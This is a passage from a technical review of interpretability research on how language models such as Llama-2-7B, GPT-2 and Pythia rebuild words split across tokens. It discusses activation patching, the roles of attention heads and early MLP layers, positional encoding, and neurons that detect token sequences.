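Patches in Layer 0 had no effect, but some information about the first token probably still reaches the last position there. Layer 0 has its own attention heads, and Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences and found that Layers 0 and 1 both favor recent tokens. The null result shows only that replacing this information isn't enough to change the outcome while Layer 1 still copies information from "err". Layer 1 is also one of the two layers in which Kaplan and colleagues measured extra attention within split words, so the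 correlational and causal evidence agree on where the first token starts to matter.

In the pairs with the same first token, the same attention patch closed just 1% of the gap. The reverse patch, which gave the successful run the failed run's attention output, lowered the successful run's similarity to its own word only from 0.94 to 0.92. The patches had little effect because the two attention outputs are almost the same vector. Busigin and Pinter measured the outputs' cosine similarity, both for the whole attention layer and for the three heads that mattered most.

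| Output in Layer 1 | Words with the same first token | Words with different first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention layer | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

The direction of head 27's output depends almost entirely on the first token. The contrast is weaker for the whole layer because much of its output is the same for all inputs.

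The attention output for "fo|lder", which the model rebuilds, is nearly the same as for "fo|od", which it doesn't. This also rules out the idea that attention merely signals that two tokens belong together.

### Three heads and a weak direction

Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each layer, and three of them produce most of the effect in Layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, well above 24%, the sum of the two separate results. This may be because when only head 27 carries information about "po", the other two still supply information about "err", and the signals conflict. The remaining heads each contribute a little, and together they account for the difference between 39% and the full 53%.

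The value vectors at the first position carry almost all of this effect. Patching the queries, keys or attention weights made a negligible difference, so the heads attend to the first token in much the same way in both runs, and the outcome depends on what they copy from it. This doesn't settle whether heads attend differently when a word is split, since both members of every pair are split words. The inputs are also so short that, besides the first token, a head can attend only to the opening marker and the last token itself.

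The choice is much wider in ordinary text, where Ferrando and Voita identified previous-token and subword-merging heads. They counted a head as a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence fell on the preceding token. Subword-merging heads didn't meet that criterion but carried information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones, and they mattered only at those later pieces. Busigin and Pinter don't compare their three heads with this classification.

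Busigin and Pinter also compared each head's output with the embedding of the whole word, such as "poor". The cosine similarity averaged 0.053 for the three main heads and −0.01 for the others. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in size, so 0.053 is small but more than chance would usually produce. The heads' combined projection onto the whole word's embedding also had a rank correlation of 0.52 with how well the model combined the tokens into the word.

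Busigin and Pinter call this a nudge toward the whole word, but at a cosine of 0.053, the component in that direction accounts for only $0.053^2$, or about 0.3%, of the squared length of the output. The other 99.7% could well contain information about the first token that matters just as much. One could test this by patching only the component that points toward the whole word and measuring how much of the 39% remained. The correlation of 0.52 doesn't show whether that component causes the word to form.

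### The MLP in Layer 1

If attention passes on nearly the same vector for "fo|lder" and "fo|od", something else must explain the difference between success and failure. When Busigin and Pinter patched the Layer 1 MLP's output in these pairs, it closed 53% of the gap. No other patch produced a meaningful reconstruction. They conclude that attention supplies information about the first token and the MLP then combines it with the last one, and they find the same order in eleven other models.

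To test whether the model needs the Layer 1 MLP's output, Busigin and Pinter set it to zero at the last position in runs that normally succeed. Canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP layer, though removing the Layer 0 MLP's output caused a similar drop. Beyond Layer 3, removing any single MLP output left canonicity above 0.93. The Layer 1 MLP therefore matters a good deal, but the model can partly rebuild the word without it, since 0.78 is still well above the average of 0.65 in the bottom fifth of splits.

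Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the MLP output by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1 and then declined, with no threshold or sudden step. Scaling the output at the first position had almost no effect, so the MLP output that matters is the one at the last token. The scaling acts on the MLP's finished output, so the smooth curve is weak evidence about how the MLP produced it, though Busigin and Pinter take it as evidence against the retrieval of a stored entry.

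Kaplan and colleagues had placed the MLP layers' role slightly later in the same model, beginning around Layers 3 and 4. They split suffixed words into two tokens, such as "eat" and "ing", and applied the logit lens to each MLP output at the last token. Only about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32, produced an output that matched the whole word. When they deleted just those outputs, the share of words that the logit lens could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect.

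That experiment is somewhat circular, because the logit lens both selected the outputs and measured the damage. A second test avoids the problem by measuring the accuracy of the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split country names into two tokens and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time, versus 95% with intact names. Accuracy fell to 74% when they deleted random MLP outputs and to 41% when they deleted the ones that matched the country's name. This is good causal evidence that MLP outputs help the model use a split word.

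The results can be compatible despite the difference in layers. The logit lens detects an MLP output only when it resembles the embedding of the whole word. A Layer 1 output can help form the word without resembling that embedding, and patching would detect that contribution.

### Ordinary words, unrelated words and predictions

Attention layers pass information between tokens all the time, so the 53% for Layer 1 attention might not be specific to words. To check, Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, paired so that they shared the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Since "the cat" has no single-token version, they measured how much closer the patch brought a run to the one it was taken from. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words.

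The eightfold difference suggests that Layer 1 attention matters much more within words than between them, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Busigin and Pinter selected the split-word pairs for a large difference in canonicity, which is undefined for ordinary sequences. Replacing "a" with "the" also changes the meaning of "cat" much less than replacing "err" with "po" changes the meaning of "or". A closer control would use two-word phrases whose first word changes the sense of the second, such as "hot dog" and "guard dog".

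To test whether any foreign vector would have a similar effect, Busigin and Pinter ran a second control in which they patched from an unrelated split word, such as "ta|ble", instead of the successful partner. They checked whether the patches changed the model's next-token predictions as well as its internal vectors. The table shows how often the model's top prediction matched its top prediction after the successful word's single-token form, and the similarity to that form at Layer 30.

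| Run | Attention patch: same next token | Attention patch: similarity | MLP patch: same next token | MLP patch: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed split, no patch | 3.5% | 0.44 | 1.9% | 0.41 |
| Patch from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 0.48 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| Patch from the successful partner | 27.6% | 0.69 | 26.8% | 0.68 |
| Successful split, no patch | 60.4% | 0.91 | 64.0% | 0.93 |

The attention patch closed 42% of the gap in next-token agreement and the MLP patch closed 40%, compared with 1% and 2% for patches from unrelated words. So the interventions change the model's predictions, but somewhat less than they change its vectors. Even with the right patch, the model's top prediction differed from its top prediction after the intact word almost three times out of four, partly because successful splits agree with the intact word only about 60% of the time.

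### Does the MLP patch show that the tokens were combined?

The evidence that attention passes on information about the first token is fairly strong, because when two words share their last token, an attention patch can succeed only by carrying information from the first. The MLP patch doesn't isolate the first token's contribution in this way. "fo|lder" and "fo|od" differ in their second token, so the output of the Layer 1 MLP would differ between them even if it contained nothing about "fo".

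In this design, a patch can succeed just by supplying the second token, which later layers can then combine with the "fo" that attention supplies in either run. In the extreme case, replacing the embedding of "od" with the embedding of "lder" at the input of Layer 0 would make the failed run identical to the successful one. The patch would close 100% of the gap, although the embedding of "lder" contains no information about "fo".

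Early MLP layers in some models do pass on information about the current token alone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) cites earlier findings that GPT-2 Small components that use the current token's identity often depend more on the output of the Layer 0 MLP than on the embedding itself. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream just after that MLP even lowered the model's average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The patches from unrelated words don't rule out this explanation for Llama-2-7B, because they bring in the wrong second token as well as the wrong first one.

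Busigin and Pinter found no meaningful effect from patching any component other than the Layer 1 MLP. This counts against the idea that information about the second token is enough, because patching the Layer 0 MLP should then have helped too. But the Layer 0 output might be too weak on its own. A more direct test would take the MLP output from a word with the same second token but a different first one, such as "ho|lder", and place it in the run on "fo|od". The result should move toward "folder" if the output carried only "lder", and toward "holder" if it already carried the combination.

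In the pairs with a shared last token, information about the second token alone is the same in both runs, so an MLP patch can have an effect only through the first token. The effect peaked at 28% in Layer 2 and declined gradually in later layers. MLP outputs in the early layers must therefore depend on the first token to some extent.

But the same result implies that some of the information attention adds must bypass the Layer 1 MLP and reach later layers through the residual stream. Copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap. If attention influenced the outcome only through the Layer 1 MLP, copying that MLP's output should have closed about as much. It closed no more than the 28% found in Layer 2. The combining seems to be spread over the first few MLP layers rather than completed in Layer 1.

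Heimersheim and Nanda explain how to separate such routes with path patching, which sends the altered vector to one chosen component, whereas an ordinary patch sends it to every later component. Here, the Layer 1 MLP would receive the attention output from "po|or" while all later layers received the original one from "err|or". If the patch still closed most of the 53%, the Layer 1 MLP would be the main route after all.

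Even an output that depends on both tokens need not combine them. It could be the sum of one vector for the first token and another for the second, which would give no sign that the two form a word. Google DeepMind devised a test for this, which it called the non-linear excess, in its study of athletes' names. With $f$ as the activation of a neuron or another number inside the model, a version for words would be

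$$f(\text{fo},\text{lder}) - f(\text{ho},\text{lder}) - f(\text{fo},\text{od}) + f(\text{ho},\text{od}).$$

Any contribution that depends on only one of the tokens appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If $f$ is a sum of such contributions, the result is zero. If $f$ is 1 for "folder" and 0 for "holder", "food" and "hood", the result is 1, which shows that $f$ depends on the combination of tokens.

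The team also tested whole MLP outputs for the same kind of additivity. In Layers 2 to 6, most outputs were 60 to 70% of the way from fully additive to not additive at all. Early MLP layers can therefore combine tokens in this stronger sense, at least for first names and surnames in Pythia 2.8B. The patching experiments on Llama-2-7B are compatible with this conclusion but don't test it directly.

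### Words that already have a token

All the words in these experiments also exist as single tokens, because canonicity compares a split word with its intact version. The method therefore can't be applied to "northeastern", or to most of the rare words, technical terms and names for which detokenization matters most. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles such words.

There is reason to expect some difference between natural and artificial splits. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer normally keeps "poor" as one token, so the word will rarely, if ever, have appeared as "po" and "or" in training. "Northeastern" has appeared in the same four pieces many times. The model may therefore recover words better from natural splits. It may also process artificial splits more like misspellings, using a mechanism that normal text seldom requires. Kaplan and colleagues measured the extra attention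 in Layers 1 and 2 on words that the tokenizer splits by itself, which suggests that at least the first step is similar, though that evidence is correlational.

Canonicity may also count some successes as failures, because it measures whether the model produces the same vector as for the intact word, and a different vector might work equally well for later layers. For words without a single-token version, researchers would need another reference vector or a test of what the model can do with the word.

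## Longer words and differences between models

In a two-token word, the first token is directly before the last, so a previous-token head can copy from it in one step. In "northeastern" ([_n, ort, he, astern]), the first token is three positions before the last. Some heads attend that far back, such as the subjoiner head in Pythia 2.8B. Information can also move in stages. A head can copy something about "_n" into the residual stream at "ort", and a head at a later position can then copy it from "ort".

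### How depth grows with the number of tokens

To see how much more depth longer words need, Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into two to six tokens in Llama-2-7B. They kept canonicity and the paired design, using pairs whose splits differ only in the first token, such as "_ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "_part|ic|ipa|tion". They copied the whole residual stream at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap this closed.

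For two-token words, copying the output of Layer 2 closed at least 80% of the gap. Words of three and four tokens reached that level at Layer 5, and words of six tokens at Layer 6. Going from two to three tokens added about three layers, but each further token added less than one on average. A relay that always moved information one position per layer would add one layer for every token.

The 80% mark shows when most of the information about the first token has reached the last position. The word may still be unfinished at that point. The two runs differ only in their first token, so the patch mainly needs to supply information about that token, and later layers can still combine the tokens. The mark also depends on those later layers, because the earlier positions in the failed run still hold the wrong first token, and later heads may copy it in again.

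The position of the differing token matters as well as the number of tokens. In 4,609 pairs of three-token splits that differed only in the middle token, the patch reached 80% at Layer 3, compared with Layer 5 when the first token differed. Busigin and Pinter attribute this to the middle token's shorter distance from the last position. Another possible explanation is that a wrong middle token can affect only its own position and the last one, while a wrong first token can also affect the middle position, where later heads may read the error. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

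### Corrupting the middle positions

Busigin and Pinter tested directly whether middle positions pass on information about the first token. In a successful run, they replaced the residual stream at one middle position and layer with the corresponding vector from the failed run. Both runs have the same middle tokens, so the replacement can do harm only through information about the wrong first token that attention has copied to that position. If canonicity at the last position falls, some of the information about the first token must have come through the middle position.

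The effect of the replacement depends on the layer where it happens. If it happens too early, heads in later layers can still fetch the right first token from position 1, and if it happens too late, the later positions have already copied the information they use.

In five-token words, each middle position had most of its effect within a window of two to three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. The timing didn't depend on word length. The second position had its largest effect at Layer 2 in both three-token and five-token words, and the third had its largest effect at Layer 3 in both four-token and five-token words.

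Corrupting the single middle position of three-token words lowered canonicity by at most 9%, and corrupting all three middle positions of five-token words together lowered it by up to 21%. Both drops were largest at Layer 2. These percentages are relative to the successful run's canonicity, and they understate the effect because even a failed split is fairly similar to the successful word. If longer words resemble the two-token pairs, whose canonicity was 0.91 in successful runs and 0.44 in failed ones, the drops are about a sixth and two-fifths of the gap between those values. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position in other ways, either directly from the first token or through the middle positions at a different layer.

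The joint drop was also 1.4 times the sum of the single-position drops in four-token words and 1.6 times the sum in five-token words. Busigin and Pinter see this as a sign of redundancy. When only one position is corrupt, the others still supply the right first token, which makes the drop smaller. Since information can skip positions, the number of possible routes doubles with each middle position, from two in a three-token word to eight in a five-token word. These parallel routes would explain why extra tokens add so little depth. The larger joint drop isn't conclusive evidence of redundancy, though, because a nonlinear MLP layer could also respond more strongly to several errors at once than to each one separately.

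### A four-token word, layer by layer

The table applies these timings to "_ant|ic|ipa|tion". The timings are averages over many words, so the table shows the typical course rather than measurements of this particular word.

| Layer | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stream at each position consists largely of its own token. "tion" could still end "participation" or "nation". | Inferred from the two-token patches |
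| 1 | Heads at "ic" copy information about "_ant". Heads at "tion" can copy from any of the earlier pieces. | Inferred from the two-token patches |
| 2 | "ic" reaches its peak as a relay for "_ant". | Measured |
| 3 | Heads at "ipa" and "tion" read from "ic", and "ipa" reaches its own peak as a relay. | Peak measured, reading inferred |
| 4 | Heads at "tion" read from "ipa", and the MLP layer combines what has arrived. | Inferred |
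| 5 | The stream at "tion" holds enough about "_ant" to close 80% of the gap. | Measured |

The MLP layers at "ic" and "ipa" also run at every step, so later positions may receive a partial combination such as "antic" and not just a copy of "_ant". The corruption test can't distinguish these two cases, because both the combination and the copy would differ between "anticipation" and "participation".

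### Words split into characters

Attention within a word also matters when every character is a separate token. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the residual stream with the model's input embeddings and counted how many of the original tokens appeared among the top five matches at any character position. When they blocked attention between characters of the same original token in the first five layers, this number fell in all three models.

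They also blocked this attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Accuracy on the questions dropped substantially when the block began early and much less when it began late. This is causal evidence that the model gathers information within words in its early layers. However, the mask, as the paper defines it, also stops each character from attending to itself, which may account for some of the drop.

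Longer tokens were harder to recover in two of the three models. In Qwen, the best score in any layer was 0.86 for tokens of two characters and 0.39 for tokens of five or more characters. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.72 in Llama but was nearly the same in Gemma, at 0.83 and 0.82.

### Twelve models compared

Attention also comes before the MLP layers in the other eleven models Busigin and Pinter tested, but the number of layers involved varies widely and appears to depend on the positional encoding. Five of the twelve models, including two sizes of GPT-2, use learned absolute positions, and BLOOM uses ALiBi's distance penalty. The other six use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

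The last three columns of the table give the first layer at which copying the residual stream at the last position closes 80% of the gap.

| Model | Encoding | Blocks | Gap closed at Layer 1, two tokens | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
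| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | Rotary | 24, 16, 32 | 59.9–74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |

For two-token words, all six rotary models reach 80% by Layer 3, while the five models with learned positions reach it between Layers 5 and 10. BLOOM falls between the two groups only for words split into few tokens. For four-token words, it needs as many layers as GPT-2 XL, the slowest of the models with learned positions.

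Model size doesn't explain the difference. The largest Pythia model has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, but both need the same number of layers for each word length. In the OPT family, the larger model needs more layers than the smaller one.

The groups are less distinct when depth is measured as a fraction of the network's layers. Pythia-1B reaches 80% after four of its 16 blocks, a quarter of the network, and GPT-2 XL after eight of its 48, a sixth. The positional encoding therefore predicts the number of layers a model needs better than it predicts the fraction.

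Rotary encoding doesn't guarantee early recovery either. The three models Yang and colleagues studied all use it, yet Gemma recovered most words from characters in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues found no single architectural feature that explained the differences between families. However, their score requires a vector to resemble a token's input embedding, so it may detect a word later than patching would.

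### GPT-J and GPT-Neo

The most informative comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which have the same training data (the Pile) and the same tokenizer (GPT-2's). For two-token words, GPT-J reaches 80% at Layer 1 and GPT-Neo at Layer 5. At Layer 1, GPT-J is at 82.8% and GPT-Neo is at 4.0%. The tokenizer and training data can't explain this difference.

But the two models differ in more than their positional encoding. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and GPT-Neo 1.3 billion, though the Pythia results suggest size matters little. GPT-Neo also restricts attention to a window of 256 tokens in every other layer, according to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023). The test words fit easily inside that window, but the limit could still have affected what the heads learned in training.

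The models also differ in the order of computation. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a design almost identical to GPT-J's, in which the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel. The Pythia models also run these layers in parallel (*Pythia*, 2023), so four of the six rotary models have this feature too. Early detokenization doesn't require parallel layers, since Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B run theirs in sequence and still reach 80% at Layer 2.

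GPT-J's parallel design also shows why reaching the 80% mark can't mean that the word is complete. The MLP in Layer 1 can't use what attention brings in at that layer, because both start from the same input. Any combining that needs this information has to wait until Layer 2 or later, by which point the patch has already closed 82.8% of the gap.

The percentages for the two models also use different minimum gaps in canonicity. Busigin and Pinter required the members of a pair to differ by at least 0.15 for GPT-J but only 0.05 for GPT-Neo, based on how widely similarities spread in each model. GPT-Neo's figures may therefore be noisier.

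### Why positional encoding might matter

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token sharply in Layer 1 and copy from it in one step. A model with learned absolute positions must first compute which position comes just before the current one, so its copying may spread over several layers. They state that this explanation is untested.

The first half is plausible on mathematical grounds. Rotary encoding applies a rotation $R_i$ to the query at position $i$ and $R_j$ to the key at position $j$, and in the score the two combine into a single rotation that depends only on the distance between the positions:

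$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, used this property to construct a previous-token head. Every position has the same key, and the query is that key turned by one step, so that it lines up with the key one position back. The encoding rotates the dimensions in pairs, each at its own speed. A pair that turns by $g$ radians per token contributes an amount proportional to

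$$\cos\big(g\,(j-i+1)\big).$$

For the fastest pair, $g = 1$, and the cosine is 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the current token and the token two back, and −0.42 for the token three back. It rises again to 0.96 for the token seven back, so the head also needs slower pairs to rule out that token. Longer query and key vectors magnify these differences, and the softmax can then put nearly all the weight on the previous token.

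Barbero and colleagues proved that this works to any desired precision for texts up to a fixed length, and found a very similar head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. Another head in that model attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. So a rotary head's attention to the previous token can depend on what that token is. This is one part of the switch missing from the account of GPT-2.

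Rotary encoding doesn't by itself make a model prefer nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues showed that with random queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance, so a rotary model still has to learn where to attend. Kamoda and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that a preference for nearby tokens may be obvious in rotary models because the encoding is fixed before training.

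The second half of the explanation is less secure, because models with learned positions also have previous-token heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports strong ones in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, and explains that a model can build them by matching the vectors of adjacent positions. In GPT-2 Small, the positional terms of a Layer 0 head put nearly all the attention weight on the last few tokens. This is less selective than attending to exactly one token, so these models could still be slower, but they don't need several layers to attend to nearby tokens.

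ALiBi may be slower because it penalizes the current token least. Its penalty can't make a head prefer the previous token to the current one, so that preference must come from the tokens' content. This fits the finding in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* that the previous-token heads of a smaller BLOOM model resemble those of models with learned positions.

The twelve models come from only eight families and were not trained to isolate the effect of positional encoding. For a controlled comparison, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer models that differed only in their encoding. Each model had to judge the distance between two marked words in a random sequence. In the rotary model, a single head in the first layer handled nearly all the positional processing, and removing it cut accuracy by about 60%. When Gu and colleagues added absolute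 position vectors to the rotary model, this processing spread over more heads in the first layer and became concentrated again in deeper layers.

This supports the idea that rotary encoding favors early, specialized heads. But judging distances is a different task from detokenization, and the other encodings rank differently on the two. Absolute position encoding came second in Gu and colleagues' test, ahead of ALiBi, whereas BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, needs fewer layers for two-token words than most models with learned positions. A direct test would be to train language models that differ only in encoding and repeat Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments on them.

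### The first layer of GPT-2

Kamoda and colleagues analyzed GPT-2's weights and found Layer 0 heads that attend more to pieces of the same word, such as "Tok" when the current token is "yo". The GPT-2 results seem to conflict with this, since copying the residual stream at the output of Layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap in GPT-2 Large and XL.

Affinity determines only where a head attends. When a Layer 0 head at "yo" attends to "Tok", it copies a vector that contains nothing about "yo", and MLP layers still have to combine the two tokens into "Tokyo". Copying the result of this step into another run has little effect because heads keep attending to the first token for several more layers. In the models with learned positions, the first position stays essential through Layers 5 to 8. Later heads in the failed run can therefore bring in the wrong first token again and outweigh the patched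 information. The 2.3% result means that the early information doesn't determine the outcome, though some information may well have arrived.

Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization isn't confined to the first layer, but suggest that Layer 0 may contain the main mechanism in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. Results from the larger GPT-2 models give some reason to doubt this. Both models reach 80% at Layer 7 for two-token words, although one has 36 blocks and the other 48, so the number of layers needed doesn't seem to scale with the size of the network. If GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern, a two-token word would take eight of its 12 blocks. Busigin and Pinter didn't include GPT-2 Small among their twelve models.

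## Neurons that respond to particular token sequences

The patching experiments treat each MLP layer as a unit, but a layer consists of thousands of neurons. A single neuron at "ing" can respond to the whole of "Trending" once attention has copied in "Trend". Leaving normalization aside, a neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ has the activation

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If $x$ is the sum of a vector $c$ for the current token and a vector $p$ that a head copied from the previous one, then $w \cdot x = w \cdot c + w \cdot p$. The neuron adds a score for the current token to a score for the previous token, and the nonlinear function turns the total into an activation.

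*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version of such a detector. Suppose each score is 1 for the right token and 0 for any other, and the bias is −1. The neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where $x$ and $y$ are now the two scores and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 for "trend" followed by "ing", and 0 if either token is different. By Google DeepMind's test, the neuron's non-linear excess is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so it does more than add up the two tokens' separate effects.

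### Reading words and writing them out

Elhage and colleagues found neurons like this, including the one for "Trend|ing", in the early layers of models with 16 to 64 layers. Other early neurons respond to a token only in a certain kind of text. One responds to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of the three responds to the English word. These neurons depend on the language of the passage, so they need information from further back than the previous token.

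Neurons in late layers often do the reverse, which Elhage and colleagues call retokenization. One neuron in the last layer is active at "st" and raises the probability that "rag" comes next, which helps the model write "st|rag|glers". Another is active at "n" and promotes "app", as in "n|app|ies". Each neuron acts like an extra item in the output vocabulary that is available only after certain tokens.

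Neurons that recognize a token sequence can be hard to tell apart from neurons that carry out an earlier choice of words because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, both would promote the same next token. For example, when a model writes "Eiffel Tower" in several tokens, a neuron active at "iff" may be carrying out a choice that an earlier layer made at an earlier position, or it may have recognized the start of the name only at "iff".

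Elhage and colleagues found these neurons in models with an unusual activation function, SoLU, which they designed to make neurons easier to interpret. It multiplies each value by its softmax weight:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Large values therefore suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while evenly spread activity such as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This encourages the model to represent a feature with one neuron instead of many. In ordinary models, the team had made almost no progress on early MLP neurons despite considerable effort, so the clean examples are weak evidence of how common such neurons are elsewhere.

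SoLU may also have hidden other features. On its own, it made a model perform like one that was 30 to 50% smaller. An extra normalization step restored performance, and Elhage and colleagues suspect it did so partly by amplifying weak activity spread over many neurons. In an informal check, one of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, unrelated text accounted for many more of the weak activations.

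In Elhage and colleagues' study, evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically looking at 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. By this measure, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many others when weakly active.

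### Compound words in Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for sequence detectors in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", that mean something quite different from their two parts. As with "Trending", the model must join two tokens into one unit, though the tokenizer splits these compounds between words rather than in the middle of one.

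The compounds came from the thousand most common two-word sequences in part of the Pile. The team dropped any pair in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, and picked the final list by hand. For "social security", the test set would contain 2,000 short sequences ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" plus a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word plus "security". A neuron that responds to only one of the two words can't separate the first group from the other two.

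Gurnee and colleagues found the relevant neurons with sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe selects the single neuron that best distinguishes the phrase from the alternatives. For each compound word, many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly.

These neurons, which first looked like dedicated detectors, also responded to other sequences when recorded on much more text. Neuron 111 in Layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "factors" after "prime". Over 300 million tokens, it also responded to "International Coven" and a huge variety of unrelated sequences. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probe alone would suggest a neuron for "prime factors", and the 20 strongest examples would suggest one for a few German words, but most of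 what the neuron responds to fits neither description.

A small group of such neurons can be far more specific than any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to phrases containing just one of the words. Each also responds to many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly, but an input that strongly activates one of the three usually doesn't activate the other two. The sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other token sequence in the text.

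This is an example of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons that each respond to several features. In Layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the 50 best single neurons identified compound words better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. This suggests that the model assigns each phrase to particular neurons rather than storing it along an arbitrary direction. One to five neurons usually stood out, followed by a long tail of less informative ones.

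All of this evidence is correlational. In other experiments, the team switched off single neurons, including one for French text, and measured how much the model's predictions got worse, but it didn't do this for the compound-word neurons. The three neurons show that "social security" is easy to detect from the layer's activations, but not that later layers use those activations to detect it.

### More sequences than neurons

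A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size of GPT-2's, allows $50{,}257^2 \approx 2.5$ billion bigrams and about 127 trillion three-token sequences. The largest Pythia model in the study has 524,288 neurons across its 32 layers, or about one for every 4,800 possible bigrams. The smallest has 12,288, or about one for every 206,000.

Most of these bigrams never occur in real text, so the comparison exaggerates the shortage. Gurnee and colleagues argue that useful sequences still outnumber neurons, since people's names are among them. They guess, plausibly, that GPT-3 has learned the names of more people than it has neurons (about 5 million).

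When features share neurons, one feature can interfere with another. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two forms of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and partly activates the neurons of an absent feature. The model can handle this by ignoring activations below a threshold. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and their effects add up. The model must then treat medium and high activations as the same while still separating both from low ones, which a function like ReLU is poorly suited to do.

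Bigrams never cause simultaneous interference with one another, because each position ends exactly one bigram. For example, a token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors". A bigram is also either present or absent, whereas a model may have to detect French text from many small clues, and a weak signal for French is hard to distinguish from interference.

### Six phrases in four neurons

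In an invented example, four neurons, A to D, each compute $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, but each responds to three first words and three second words. Neuron A responds to "social", "prime" or "credit" as the previous token and "security", "factors" or "card" as the current one. Each phrase activates a different pair of neurons.

| Phrase | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
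| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| credit card | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| high school | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| social pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four neurons responds to only one phrase, and neuron A also responds to "social factors", which mixes the words of two phrases. But a neuron in a later layer can detect "social security" by computing $\text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, which is 1 for that phrase and 0 for every other row of the table. Later neurons can detect the other five phrases the same way, so four neurons are enough to represent six phrases.

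The savings grow quickly with the number of neurons. One layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons, which can form about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three.

In this example, it matters that only one bigram can end at a given position. If "social security" and "living room" could both end at the same position, all four neurons would be active, and the later layer would detect all six phrases at once.

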